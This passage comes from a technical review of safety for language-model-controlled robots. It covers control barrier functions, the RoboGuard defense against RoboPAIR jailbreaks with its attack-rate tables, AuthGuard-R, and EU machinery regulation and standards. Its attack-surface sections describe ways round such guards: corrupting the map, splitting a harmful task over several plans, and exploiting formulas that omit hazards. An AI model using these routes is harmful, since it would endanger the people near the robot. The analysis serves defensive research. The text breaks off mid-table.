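The November version reports runs with a real Jackal in an office. In these runs, a simpler monitor with a fixed clearance limit of 1.00 m, rather than the learned formula, triggered the replanning. When a person stepped into the robot's path, the system marked a circle with a 1 m radius around them as impassable and sent the waypoints again, which took 202 to 241 milliseconds. A slower process parked the robot and switched to another plan.

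The team reports four such runs, all of which completed the avoidance and replanning cycle, and presents them as demonstrations, not as a success rate. The largest breach of the 1.00 m limit in each run ranged from 0.667 m to 0.975 m, so in one run the measured clearance fell to 2.5 cm. The figures do not show whether the robot or the person closed the gap. In either case, the monitor responds to a breach but does not prevent it.

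The real-robot runs are therefore not evidence for the learned formula. EvoPlan can support the claim that a route that passes the check satisfies the formula if people move as predicted, the robot follows the waypoints as planned, and the readings are accurate. If no acceptable route exists, the system may still let the robot come too close, as it did in the factory.

### Room to brake

A robot moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 1.5 m/s, braking at 1 m/s², it travels 1.125 m. If it detects someone 1 m ahead and immediately starts to brake, it reaches the person at 0.5 m/s. It still obeys the pedestrian rule, because the rule restricts only its commands. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds would add 0.3 m to its stopping distance.

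A minimum distance doesn't solve this unless it grows with speed. At 1.5 m/s, EvoPlan's time-to-collision clause allows the robot to be 0.68 m from a wall. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², it hits the wall at about 0.95 m/s. All the clauses were true at 0.68 m, but no action could then keep them true. At this braking rate, the learned formula leaves room to stop only at speeds up to about 1 m/s, but it permits 2.6 m/s.

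Predicting at least 1.5 seconds ahead, the time this robot needs to stop, would expose the problem. A designer could also include the braking distance in the rule, as G(d ≥ 0.40 + v²/2a), which requires a distance of 1.525 m at 1.5 m/s.

### Control barrier functions

STL gives a verdict on a trajectory. A control barrier function instead limits the commands that a robot may execute at each moment. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. The robot's dynamics have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The function qualifies if, in every state, some available command satisfies

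∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but it must slow its approach as h shrinks, and at h = 0 it must not cross the boundary.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) present the main theorem in *Control Barrier Functions*. Under mild smoothness conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there forever if its controller always satisfies the inequality. They also describe a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality and leaves acceptable commands unchanged, so a language model's plan can run on top of it.

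Suppose a robot controls its speed directly and drives towards a person who is standing still. With h = d − 0.40 and α(h) = h, the inequality limits the speed to d − 0.40 metres per second. If the plan specifies 1 m/s, the filter leaves that speed unchanged until the distance falls to 1.40 m, then reduces it to 0.5 m/s at 0.90 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.50 m. The distance approaches 0.40 m but never reaches it.

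A robot with real mass controls its acceleration, not its speed. The rate of change of d − 0.40 is then −v, which doesn't contain the command, so the inequality cannot limit it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the command must appear in the first derivative of h. Including the braking distance solves this:

h = d − 0.40 − v²/2a

If u is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). This rate must not be negative at the boundary, so a moving robot must brake there at its full deceleration a.

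### What the barrier proof assumes

The proof holds for the model in the inequality. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.25 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. A robot at the boundary calculated for 1 m/s² has only 1.525 m left, so it reaches the person at about 0.85 m/s.

The theorem also assumes that the controller updates continuously. With α(h) = 20h, the speed-controlled robot may drive at 1 m/s when it is 0.45 m away. If it holds that command for a tenth of a second, it ends up 0.35 m away. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, point out that satisfying the inequality only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety. They restore the guarantee by tightening the inequality by a margin that depends on how far the state can drift between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023)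 proves the weaker result that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged safe set if the errors from holding a command are small.

Some situations also have no safe command. If a person walks towards the robot faster than it can back away, nothing it does will keep them 0.40 m apart. Tumova and colleagues say that finding valid barrier functions is an open problem for robots whose commands have limits, which includes every real robot.

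Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modeling errors can push a system out of its safe set, and they prove that the same controllers then steer it back. This helps a robot that has drifted a few centimetres too close to an obstacle, but it cannot undo a collision.

### Errors and hazards outside the formula

Rules about measured motion can express what the plan-level rules could not, such as how close the paper is to the oven or how long the robot stands in a doorway. They still depend on the detector. As with the pedestrian rule, the robot can satisfy them while driving into someone the detector missed.

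The robot may also fail to carry out the motion the program checked. In another set of simulated missions, EvoPlan's robot had to find objects and, in some trials, inspect them. It completed seven of ten trials. Every plan the planner returned was valid, but in the failed trials Nav2 abandoned between 4 and 10 navigation goals. Designers can allow for some error of this kind. Tumova and colleagues describe a method that computes the largest disturbance under which an underwater vehicle can still satisfy its rule, so that an operator can compare that limit with the current before launch.

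EvoPlan's 17 clauses limit how the robot moves and how close it comes to people and objects, but none concerns what it carries. The same motion therefore gets the same score whether the robot carries a cup of boiling water or cold water, and no allowance for error covers the extra hazard, because the formula omits it.

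## RoboGuard: formal checking against jailbreaks

The planners described so far assume an honest user. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its training or its operator forbids, and when the model plans for a robot, this can lead to a physical attack. RoboPAIR, an automated jailbreaking method, has made even commercial robots behave dangerously. Some of the same researchers developed RoboGuard, the source of the doorway formula discussed earlier, to defend against such attacks. Its formal part works as proved, but up to 5.2% of attacks still succeeded in their tests because a language model writes the formulas.

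### Two language models and an automaton

RoboGuard separates the model that plans from the model that writes the rules. The planner, an existing system called SPINE that runs on GPT-4o, receives the user's instruction and proposes a plan. The rule-writing model, which Ravichandran and colleagues call the "root-of-trust" model, is also GPT-4o but never receives the instruction.

Before the robot starts, the designer gives the second model a description of the robot's functions and a few rules in English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, the model also receives the current map, which is a graph of the regions the robot can drive to and the objects it can reach from them.

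The model goes through the rules step by step and writes formulas for each, with a short justification. RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and" into one formula, φ_safe, whose predicates name the robot's actions.

The remaining steps use no language model. A program runs the proposed plan through the automaton for φ_safe, as with the doorway rule, and passes the plan to the robot if the automaton accepts it. Otherwise, the program discards the plan and returns φ_safe.

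Suppose the map contains hall_1 and person_1, and the second model has written G(!goto(person_1)), which forbids the robot from ever going to the person. A jailbroken planner proposes goto(hall_1), goto(person_1). The second call puts the automaton in a rejecting state, so the robot then only has to obey the rule, which it can do by standing still. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the output as following the proposed plan as closely as the rules allow. Their published algorithm is cruder. It keeps or drops the whole plan, so it would not let the robot drive to the hall and stop there.

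The Safety Chip relied on experts to review every formula. RoboGuard omits that review so that its formulas can fit the robot's current surroundings. The formulas can change whenever the map does, which is too often for a person to check them.

### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The test set covers seven harmful behaviors: detonating a bomb near people, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon, knocking a shelf onto someone, entering a hazardous zone, covert surveillance and colliding with a person. Each behavior has ten differently worded prompts. The researchers ran all 70 prompts in randomized versions of three environments (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), for 210 trials per attack.

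The table shows the share of trials in which each attack succeeded. The first three attacks were prepared without access to RoboGuard. In the other four, RoboPAIR ran against the guarded robot with increasing amounts of information about the guard.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
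| RoboPAIR, given the guard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the map | – | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, given the decisions and the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, given all of these | – | 5.2% |

The planner's own training stopped nearly all the direct requests but few of the jailbreaks, and RoboGuard stopped most of the rest. The paper's headline reduction, from over 92% to below 3%, leaves out the two strongest attacks. The difference between 2.5% and 5.2% is only about six trials out of 210, but the rate rose with each increase in access. The attackers also had only 15 language-model queries per attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

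RoboGuard did not interfere with any of the harmless tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. None of these comes close to breaking a rule, so they are a weak test of whether the guard blocks legitimate work.

The researchers then tried 35 harmful prompts, five per behavior, on a real Jackal robot. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result than in simulation to the simulated scenes being harder. Chance could also explain it, since 35 trials would contain no successful attack about 44% of the time if the true success rate were 2.3%, as in simulation. The real-robot tests also included no attacker that adapted to the guard.

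### How a guarantee for every plan leaves failures

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a safe plan, "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposes. The 5.2% failure rate in the experiments is compatible with this proof, because the proof shows only that the plan satisfies φ_safe, while the experiments test whether the robot would do something harmful.

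The second model produces φ_safe from only the designer's rules and the map. The user's prompt affects which plan the planner proposes, but not which plans satisfy φ_safe. A harmful plan passes the check only if it satisfies φ_safe.

If A and H have no plan in common, no prompt can succeed, even if the attacker controls the planner completely. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't guarantee this, because a new wording may always get past it. If A and H overlap, the attacker only has to get the planner to propose a plan in both sets, and the automaton will correctly accept it.

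Failures should therefore depend more on the scene than on chance. While the formulas stay the same, a plan that passes once will pass again. Repeating a failed attack is pointless if the formulas cover the hazard, but an attacker who can read the formulas can look for hazards they omit.

The theorem also requires φ_safe to be satisfiable. If the second model wrote formulas that contradicted one another, no plan could satisfy them all, so RoboGuard could not return a safe plan.

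Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas. The second model missed some rules about sequences of events and some that depended on subtle facts about objects, such as that a hammer can be a weapon. It also had competing instructions, to produce as many constraints as safety requires and to avoid being too conservative.

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out what they contribute, supports this explanation. The researchers removed the second model's step-by-step reasoning, raised its temperature (which controls how random its output is) from 0 to 0.5, or did both. They ran RoboPAIR only in the office-building environment, so the first figure differs from the 2.3% above.

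| Model that writes the formulas | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, temperature 0 | 4.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, temperature 0.5 | 4.3% |
| No reasoning, temperature 0 | 12.8% |
| No reasoning, temperature 0.5 | 25.7% |

The automaton check and the theorem were the same in all four versions. The failure rate rose sixfold because the formulas got worse. Some missed a hazard and others described one incorrectly.

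### What an attacker could target

The guarantee covers attacks on the planner, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but it depends on several other parts of the system.

| Target | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt to the planner | Yes | The prompt has no effect on which plans pass |
| The planner itself, for example through tampered training | Yes | The check treats every plan as untrusted |
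| The map and the robot's perception | No | The formulas and predicates come from the map |
| The designer's rules | No | A hazard that no rule covers gets no formula |
| The model that writes the formulas | Only from the user's prompt | It can still make mistakes, and it reads the map |
| Software that runs after the check | No | The check covers calls, not the resulting motion |

Like SafeTap's shield, RoboGuard stands between the planner and the robot, so the planner has no way around it.

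The first limitation the researchers list is that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. In one demonstration, they told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so the second model wrote no constraints and RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot's cameras found someone, the mapping software added the person to the map, the second model wrote a formula against driving to them, and RoboGuard blocked the collision.

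The demonstration succeeded because the detector recognised the person in time. No formula can mention a person until they are on the map, so if the detector never recognises someone who is crouching or partly hidden, the second model has no basis for writing the ban. An incorrect map could therefore defeat the check without any jailbreak. The map is also the only input to the second model that changes while the robot works, so anyone who can alter the map can influence that model, even though it is kept separate from the user. Ravichandran and colleagues say that protecting against a badly compromised map requires separate safeguards for perception.

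The rules can leave gaps too. In another experiment, the researchers gave RoboGuard different rules for two new settings. A disaster-response robot had to avoid hazardous areas and not obstruct first responders, and a construction robot had to respect privacy and not harm others. Only one attack in 40 succeeded across the two settings, but the researchers tested each robot only on the two harmful behaviors its rules addressed. The disaster-response robot had no rule against harming people, and they did not test whether a jailbreak could make it hit someone. The experiment shows that designers can change the rules easily, but not whether RoboGuard prevents harmful behaviors the rules omit.

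### Harm through permitted actions

A robot can also cause harm while making only calls that the formulas allow. Suppose a construction area lies between two halls, and the second model has written G(!goto(construction_area_1)). RoboGuard's goto function searches the map for the most efficient path. The call goto(hall_2) satisfies the ban, but its route may go through the construction area. The checker would catch this only if the trace included every region on the route, and under the paper's definition of predicates it does not.

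Some of the seven harmful behaviors require no motion. A formula can forbid the robot to inspect a hammer, but if the hammer is already on the map, the planner can still answer a question about where to find a weapon. Preventing this would require checking the content of the planner's replies, which predicates like goto(region_1) do not describe.

An attacker might also spread a task over several requests. RoboGuard's algorithm starts the automaton from its initial state for every proposed plan, so it has the same weakness as the joined programs. If a robot with an arm picks up a hammer in one plan and goes to a person in the next, each plan passes, even under a rule that forbids the combination. As with the joined programs, the remedy is to start each check from the automaton state in which the previous plan ended.

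Other actions are physically harmless but not what the user wanted. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot whose planner is misled into taking a package to Room 103 instead of Room 101. The robot drives safely, so a safety check would not stop it. AuthGuard-R adds a second check that compares each action with a mission the operator has digitally signed. The mission lists the permitted objects, places, functions and times, and text that the robot reads cannot change it.

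In 240 preliminary trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B, the planners departed from the signed mission 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. The trials did not involve a robot or a simulator.

Chepuri and Srivastava's guarantee has the same structure as RoboGuard's. They prove that the gate accepts only actions within the signed mission, but they trust the software that translates the operator's request into that mission and the software that estimates the robot's position. They acknowledge that an unforgeable signature does not help if the translation names the wrong object or the robot confuses two rooms.

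### An independent re-test

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) compared RoboGuard with three other defenses in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*. SafePlan uses a language model to screen the instruction, then generates conditions for the plan and verifies the plan against them. A simpler baseline has a language model judge the finished plan and suggest revisions. RuleGraph, the team's own system, splits an instruction into parts, drops the harmful ones and plans the rest. Language models make RuleGraph's safety judgements, and a simulator checks whether the robot can physically carry out each step.

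The team generated new attack prompts for RoboGuard's 70 test cases. They also wrote 97 long instructions, most of which hide one harmful request among legitimate ones. The defenses used GPT-4o, except in the third row, where they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The first four rows show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last row shows the share of long instructions for which the system carried out all of the legitimate part and nothing else.

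| Test | RoboGuard | SafePlan | Model as judge | RuleGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard's 70 cases | 5.71% | 2.86% | 4.29% | 0% |
| Same cases, adaptive attack | 10.00% | 8.57% | 5.71% | 0% |
| Same cases, Gemini | 10.00% | 7.14% | 2.86% | 0% |
| 97 long instructions | 9.28% | 5.15% | 14.43% | 0% |
| Long instructions handled correctly | 16.49% | 19.59% | 18.56% | 83.51% |

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that passed RoboGuard to an incorrect formula. In one case, the attacker wanted the oven left on with its door open. The second model wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids turning the oven off, so the automaton accepted the dangerous plan and would have rejected one that turned the oven off. In another case, the attacker wanted a carbon monoxide detector moved off its power outlet. The formulas forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and one required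 a robot holding the detector to put it on the closet shelf where the attacker wanted it.

These errors match the attackers' requests closely, which is suspicious because RoboGuard's second model is not supposed to receive those requests. The description of the scene may have prompted the errors, or the re-test may have given the model more information than RoboGuard's design allows. In the second case, some of the failures would be due to the re-test's version of RoboGuard rather than the original design.

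RoboGuard's formal check had no clear advantage over a language model that judged the plan. On the 70 cases with GPT-4o, four attacks got past RoboGuard and three got past the judge. RoboGuard did worse than the judge in the adaptive test and with Gemini, but better on the long instructions, where nine attacks got past RoboGuard and 14 got past the judge. Most of these differences are only a few cases. Persuasion can't change an automaton's verdict, but in these tests the errors in its formulas were about as harmful as the judge's errors.

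RoboGuard and SafePlan also handled few of the long instructions correctly, because they accept or reject each instruction as a whole. RoboGuard's original tests did not show this problem because every task was either entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

RuleGraph's result is impressive, but zero successful attacks in 97 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and the team wrote the 97 instructions themselves. RuleGraph has no equivalent of RoboGuard's theorem, and the team does not claim that it can stop every attack. The comparison used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a small Gemini model. Stronger models may write more accurate formulas, which would help RoboGuard, but they may also make better judges.

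### Several layers of defense

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argued in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026) that AI-controlled robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering's summary, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they propose that developers give the models explicit rules, put safety checks at several stages of the system, and train the models on data about safety. Hamed Hassani, who also worked on RoboGuard, says there that safety "can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, likewise argues that static verification is not enough. It distinguishes the physical safety of an action from whether the action suits the situation and whether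 it respects what people want and expect.

As with the farm planner's two agents, layered guards help most when they fail for different reasons. If the same language model writes the rules for both guards, both may overlook that a hammer can be a weapon, and the second guard would add little.

A layer that works directly from the robot's sensors would fail differently from RoboGuard. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, CORE, built partly because guards at the planning level often take the map as given. CORE needs no map in advance. A vision-language model identifies safe and unsafe regions in the camera image, such as the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE then locates these regions in space and enforces them with a control barrier function, the kind of command filter described in the previous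 section. It prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods without this contextual reasoning. It also restricts the robot's motion, so it could stop a robot from driving through a construction area on its way to a permitted hall.

CORE guarantees that the robot stays within the safe regions with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the system identifies a dangerous region before the robot enters it. To estimate how reliable this detection is, CORE sets aside the worst situations, in which the vision-language model cannot recognise the hazard at all, and counts them as part of the allowed risk, so the probability is an average over many places. In a building where the model never recognises a particular hazard, CORE does not protect against it.

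## What robot safety standards ask for beyond a verified plan

CORE's designers choose how much risk to accept, and safety engineers similarly call a machine safe when the remaining risk of harm is acceptable. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as boiling water, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Ordinary temporal logic expresses neither probability nor severity, so the verdict on a formula is the same whether a violation would splash someone or scald them.

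### The standards and the law

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. arc42's *IEC 61508* describes it as a generic standard on which many industries base their own. Yang and colleagues, who had this standard in mind for the Safety Chip, describe it too narrowly as a standard for robots in factories.

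ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers risk assessment for machinery in general. Standards for particular machines build on it and take precedence where they differ. One of these, ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014), applies to personal care robots. It includes "mobile servant robots", which travel around to serve people, for example by handling objects, as a home robot that brings drinks does. The standard mainly protects people but also covers pets and property where appropriate.

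The new edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, assumes a workplace that excludes the public and has only working adults as operators (ISO, 2025). It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be developed and validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that can safely hand foam blocks to a worker may not be safe handing over knives. By the same reasoning, evidence that a planner is safe with one set of objects does not show that it is safe with another.

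These standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets binding requirements for machinery sold in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. The *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) changed this date from 14 January, which some summaries may still give.

A home robot may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. It is unclear from the text whether a robot that carries drinks counts as such an appliance. The exemption would not cover the same robot in a café.

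### A hot drink, step by step

The regulation requires manufacturers to assess and reduce risk in a fixed order, much as ISO 12100 does. The table applies that order to a home robot that brings tea to the living room, where a toddler may be playing, and includes the reliability and validation steps that the robot standards add.

| Step | For the hot drink | Contribution of a verified plan |
|---|---|---|
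| Set the limits of use | Rooms, cups and people, including foreseeable misuse | None, though the checker's model should match these limits |
| Identify hazards | Scalds from a spill, a dropped cup or a child's grab | None |
| Estimate and judge the risk | Severe injury, several trips a day, a toddler who cannot react in time | None |
| Remove or reduce the hazard by design | Cooler tea, a cup with a lid | A rule can require the lidded cup |
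| Add protective measures | Keep away from the child, slow down near people | A rule can block steps that bring the cup to the child |
| Set and demonstrate the reliability of each measure | Sensors, software, gripper and brakes | Evidence about the plan's logic only |
| Tell users about remaining risks | Warnings and instructions | None |
| Validate the result | Trials with the real robot and full cups | Counterexamples that suggest what to test |

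The first three steps determine what the formulas need to cover. BSI, the British standards body, lists collisions, falls, extreme temperatures, navigational errors and incorrect autonomous decisions among the hazards that makers of personal care robots should assess. A draft revision of ISO 13482 (ISO, 2024) has separate headings for many of these hazards and for instability while carrying loads.

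In the tea example, the robot could put the cup down past the edge of the table (a navigational error), tip over on a rug (instability), or serve the toddler the adult's cup (an incorrect decision). The rule G(holding(cup) ∧ hot(cup) → ¬near(cup, child)) covers only some of these hazards. It also stops applying once the robot lets go of the cup, so the robot could leave a hot cup on a low table without violating it.

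A reviewer can use the hazard list to look for such gaps. Each hazard should have at least one measure against it, and each formula should trace back to a hazard. The farm planner had no such list, so a row too long for the field could pass.

### Design before checking

The regulation also requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design first, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, likewise describes functional safety as just one method of dealing with hazards and gives primary importance to means such as inherently safe design.

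A formula check is normally a protective measure, so it comes second. A lid that stays on when the cup falls reduces the danger even if the planner, the camera and the checker all fail. The lid also allows an easier rule, G(holding(cup) → lidded(cup)), which doesn't require a temperature reading or the child's position. The robot could check for the lid once, before it lifts the cup.

Other requirements cannot be met by any plan. Under the European Union's regulation, nothing a machine holds may fall, even when the power fails. A rule about the plan cannot ensure this, because a power failure is not one of the plan's steps, but a gripper that stays closed without power can.

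### Stopping with a full cup

The regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. When a robot carries an open cup of liquid, these aims conflict because harder braking makes a spill more likely. When the robot brakes steadily at a rate a, the liquid's surface tilts until its slope is a/g, where g is 9.8 m/s². In a cup 8 cm wide, the liquid rises about 4 mm at the front when the robot brakes at 1 m/s², and about 12 mm at 3 m/s². If the braking starts abruptly, the liquid overshoots this slope and can rise roughly twice as far. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s needs 12.5 cm to stop at the gentler rate and about 4 cm at the harder one. The designer therefore has to choose the speed, braking rate and maximum fill level together.

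Stopping may also leave the robot in an unsafe state. ISO 13482 defines a safe state as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard. If a shield blocks every further step while the robot is holding an open cup of tea beside a toddler, the shield satisfies its formula but the robot is not in a safe state. The robot needs a fallback, such as putting the cup on a high counter. Verification could prove that such a fallback is available from every step of the plan, which is a separate property from the plan complying with its bans.

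### The formula check as a safety function

If a manufacturer relies on a formula check to reduce a risk, the check fits the regulation's definition of a safety function. The definition covers any function that implements a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. Software sold separately for this purpose can also be a "safety component", and a commercial version of the Safety Chip would probably qualify.

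IEC 61508 sets requirements for what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. A formula can express much of what the function must do, such as "do not bring a hot cup near a child". The reliability requirement is a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table gives the levels for functions that operate often or continuously, along with the 2010 edition's advice on using formal methods to specify and verify the software.

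| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | No recommendation for or against |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | Recommended |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | Highly recommended |

"Highly recommended" means that developers who choose another method have to justify it. Even at SIL 4, formal methods are one technique among many, alongside testing and hardware analysis. The recommendation also applies to the software that performs the safety function, which here is the checker. Proving that a plan satisfies a formula does not prove that the checker is free of errors, so developers would need separate evidence for the checker and the computer it runs on.

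The draft revision of ISO 13482 bases the required reliability on the severity of the harm, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. For a toddler, a scald would be severe and hard to avoid. A lid would make a scald less likely, so it could lower the reliability required of the electronics.

The check against carrying a hot cup near a child needs several parts to work in sequence. A sensor must detect the heat, a camera must find the child, the computer must run the check and the robot must carry out the resulting command. If any one of them failing makes the function fail, and failures are rare and independent, the total failure rate is roughly the sum of the separate rates:

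λ_total ≈ λ_sensing + λ_computing + λ_motion

A correct automaton removes only one source of error from the middle term.

Suppose a hot cup would come near a child ten times a day unless the check intervened, and the camera misses the child 1% of the time. The check then fails about once every ten days (240 hours), which is more than 400 times the failure rate SIL 1 allows. To meet the limit, the camera could miss the child only about once in 42,000 approaches. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 125,000 independent trials without a miss.

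This calculation only indicates the scale of the problem, because the numerical limits mainly apply to random hardware failures. For design errors, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development methods that depend on the SIL. If a camera works but the network it feeds fails to recognise a crouching child, the failure fits neither category well.

### Validation on the machine

Under ISO 13482, verification confirms with objective evidence that the robot meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Both concern the robot, so a proof about a plan can only be part of the evidence.

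For the tea robot, verification might include measuring whether it stops within its specified distance while carrying a full cup. Validation would test whether it can serve tea with acceptable risk in a home with rugs, dim light and people who move unpredictably. Tests would use lukewarm water and a dummy in place of the child. Engineers can use a model checker to find scenarios to test, such as a child entering the room just after the robot has checked that it is empty.

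According to BSI, the technical report ISO/TR 23482-1 describes methods for testing physical hazards, endurance, stability and the reliability of autonomous decisions and actions. Its companion, ISO/TR 23482-2, gives examples of risk assessments and safety-related control systems for high-risk and low-risk mobile servant robots, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482*.

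The new edition of the industrial standard, ISO 10218, also requires physical measurement, with a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the standard's functional safety requirements are now explicit rather than implied.

### AI components and rules that change

The regulation sets special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The control systems must also record data on safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must be able to keep that data for a year. People must always be able to correct the machine.

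A plan check supports the limit on tasks and space more directly than it supports any other requirement. A formula can confine the robot to listed rooms, and AuthGuard-R's signed mission lists permitted objects and functions. But the requirement is awkward for a robot marketed as able to follow any English instruction, because its manufacturer would have to define the task before sale.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behavior must also go through specific conformity assessment procedures. A classifier that decides whether a child is near the cup could be part of such a component. The regulation's definitions do not explain "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

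The manufacturer must also fix the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations. RoboGuard would have difficulty meeting this requirement because its language model writes new formulas, some of them wrong, as the map changes. Even if a manufacturer argued that the designer's English rules are the fixed part and the formulas only apply them, it would need evidence that no new formula could drop a necessary ban. The adaptive shield for the mine pump raises the same problem more directly, because it is designed to weaken a rule when an assumption fails.

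Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to cause a hazardous situation. Such attempts are hard to call unforeseeable now that jailbreaks have been published, so this requirement is a strong reason to put a check between the language model and the robot.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machines directly. The European Commission must instead add these requirements, which include risk management, human oversight, accuracy, and monitoring after sale, to the machinery regulation through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those adopted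 under the AI Act.

The revision of ISO 13482 is also close to completion. In June 2026, ISO listed it as under development, with the final text received or registered for approval. The draft includes a section on autonomous decisions and actions, with headings for safe design, protective measures, user information, and verification and validation. An annex relates the draft to the machinery regulation, so the new edition may become the main way to show that a service robot meets its requirements.

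## How papers word their guarantees, and how others repeat them

Robot safety standards define "verification", but papers on language-model robot plans use the word for very different things. In one paper it means that a model checker searched every run of a plan, and in another that a second language model read the plan and found nothing wrong. The titles often look alike, so readers have to check what kind of evidence each paper relies on.

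### Five kinds of claim

Some claims cover every run of a model. Zuzuárregui and Carpin describe the search by the farm planner's model checker, SPIN, as "ensuring that no feasible run can violate the LTL assertion". This is credible for the runs of the model that SPIN receives, but the researchers' own converter produces that model from the mission file. They argue that the model is feasible because the file has passed a syntax check, but that check cannot show that the converter preserves the mission's meaning.

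Other claims concern enforcement at run time, such as the Safety Chip paper's subtitle, "Enforcing Constraints for LLM-driven Robot Agents". Readers can trust the monitor to remove any proposed action that would break an approved formula, as long as its truth values and predictions are right. The robot may still fail to finish its task, and an action that the formulas permit may still be harmful.

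*SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system's versions "avoid crashes entirely" on one category of six simulated tasks. With two of the three language models, the system blocked the code for all six tasks, and with the third it blocked five. The claim is therefore based on only one run, which did not crash. At the 95% confidence level, one run without a crash is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 95%.

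Statistical claims bound how often something goes wrong. Dantas and colleagues describe the accuracy of ProbGuard, the monitor that warns of likely violations, as "bounded by PAC-learning guarantees". A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound relates the number of observed runs to the chance of error. It holds for future runs from the same process as the observed ones, so a new kind of task or an updated language model can invalidate it.

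Finally, some papers use "verified" for a language model's opinion. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a system for "verifying high-level task plans before their execution", in which a language model reads the plan and corrects it. The experiments are evidence of how much this improves plans, but the system does not produce a proof about any plan.

### Verification by a language model

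VerifyLLM takes a task description and a plan written by another system. A language model translates the description into a temporal-logic formula. Spot, the temporal-logic program the farm planner also uses, converts the formula into an automaton, but only to find syntax errors. The language model then checks each action alongside its neighbours and keeps it, moves it, removes it or adds a missing step before it. It repeats this until the plan stops changing.

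No program tests the plan against the formula. The system only copies the formula's predicates into the prompt for the language model. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice and never adds any tea to the cup, and the language model fixes both mistakes. The printed formula for a simplified version of the task is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

A plan that serves the cup first and heats the water last also satisfies this formula. A model checker using it could not have caught the ordering errors that VerifyLLM is meant to correct.

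Grigorev and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by removing it and comparing the resulting plans with reference plans for household tasks. The match score is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both plans, divided by the length of the longer plan. The other columns give average error counts per plan.

| Version | Match score | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
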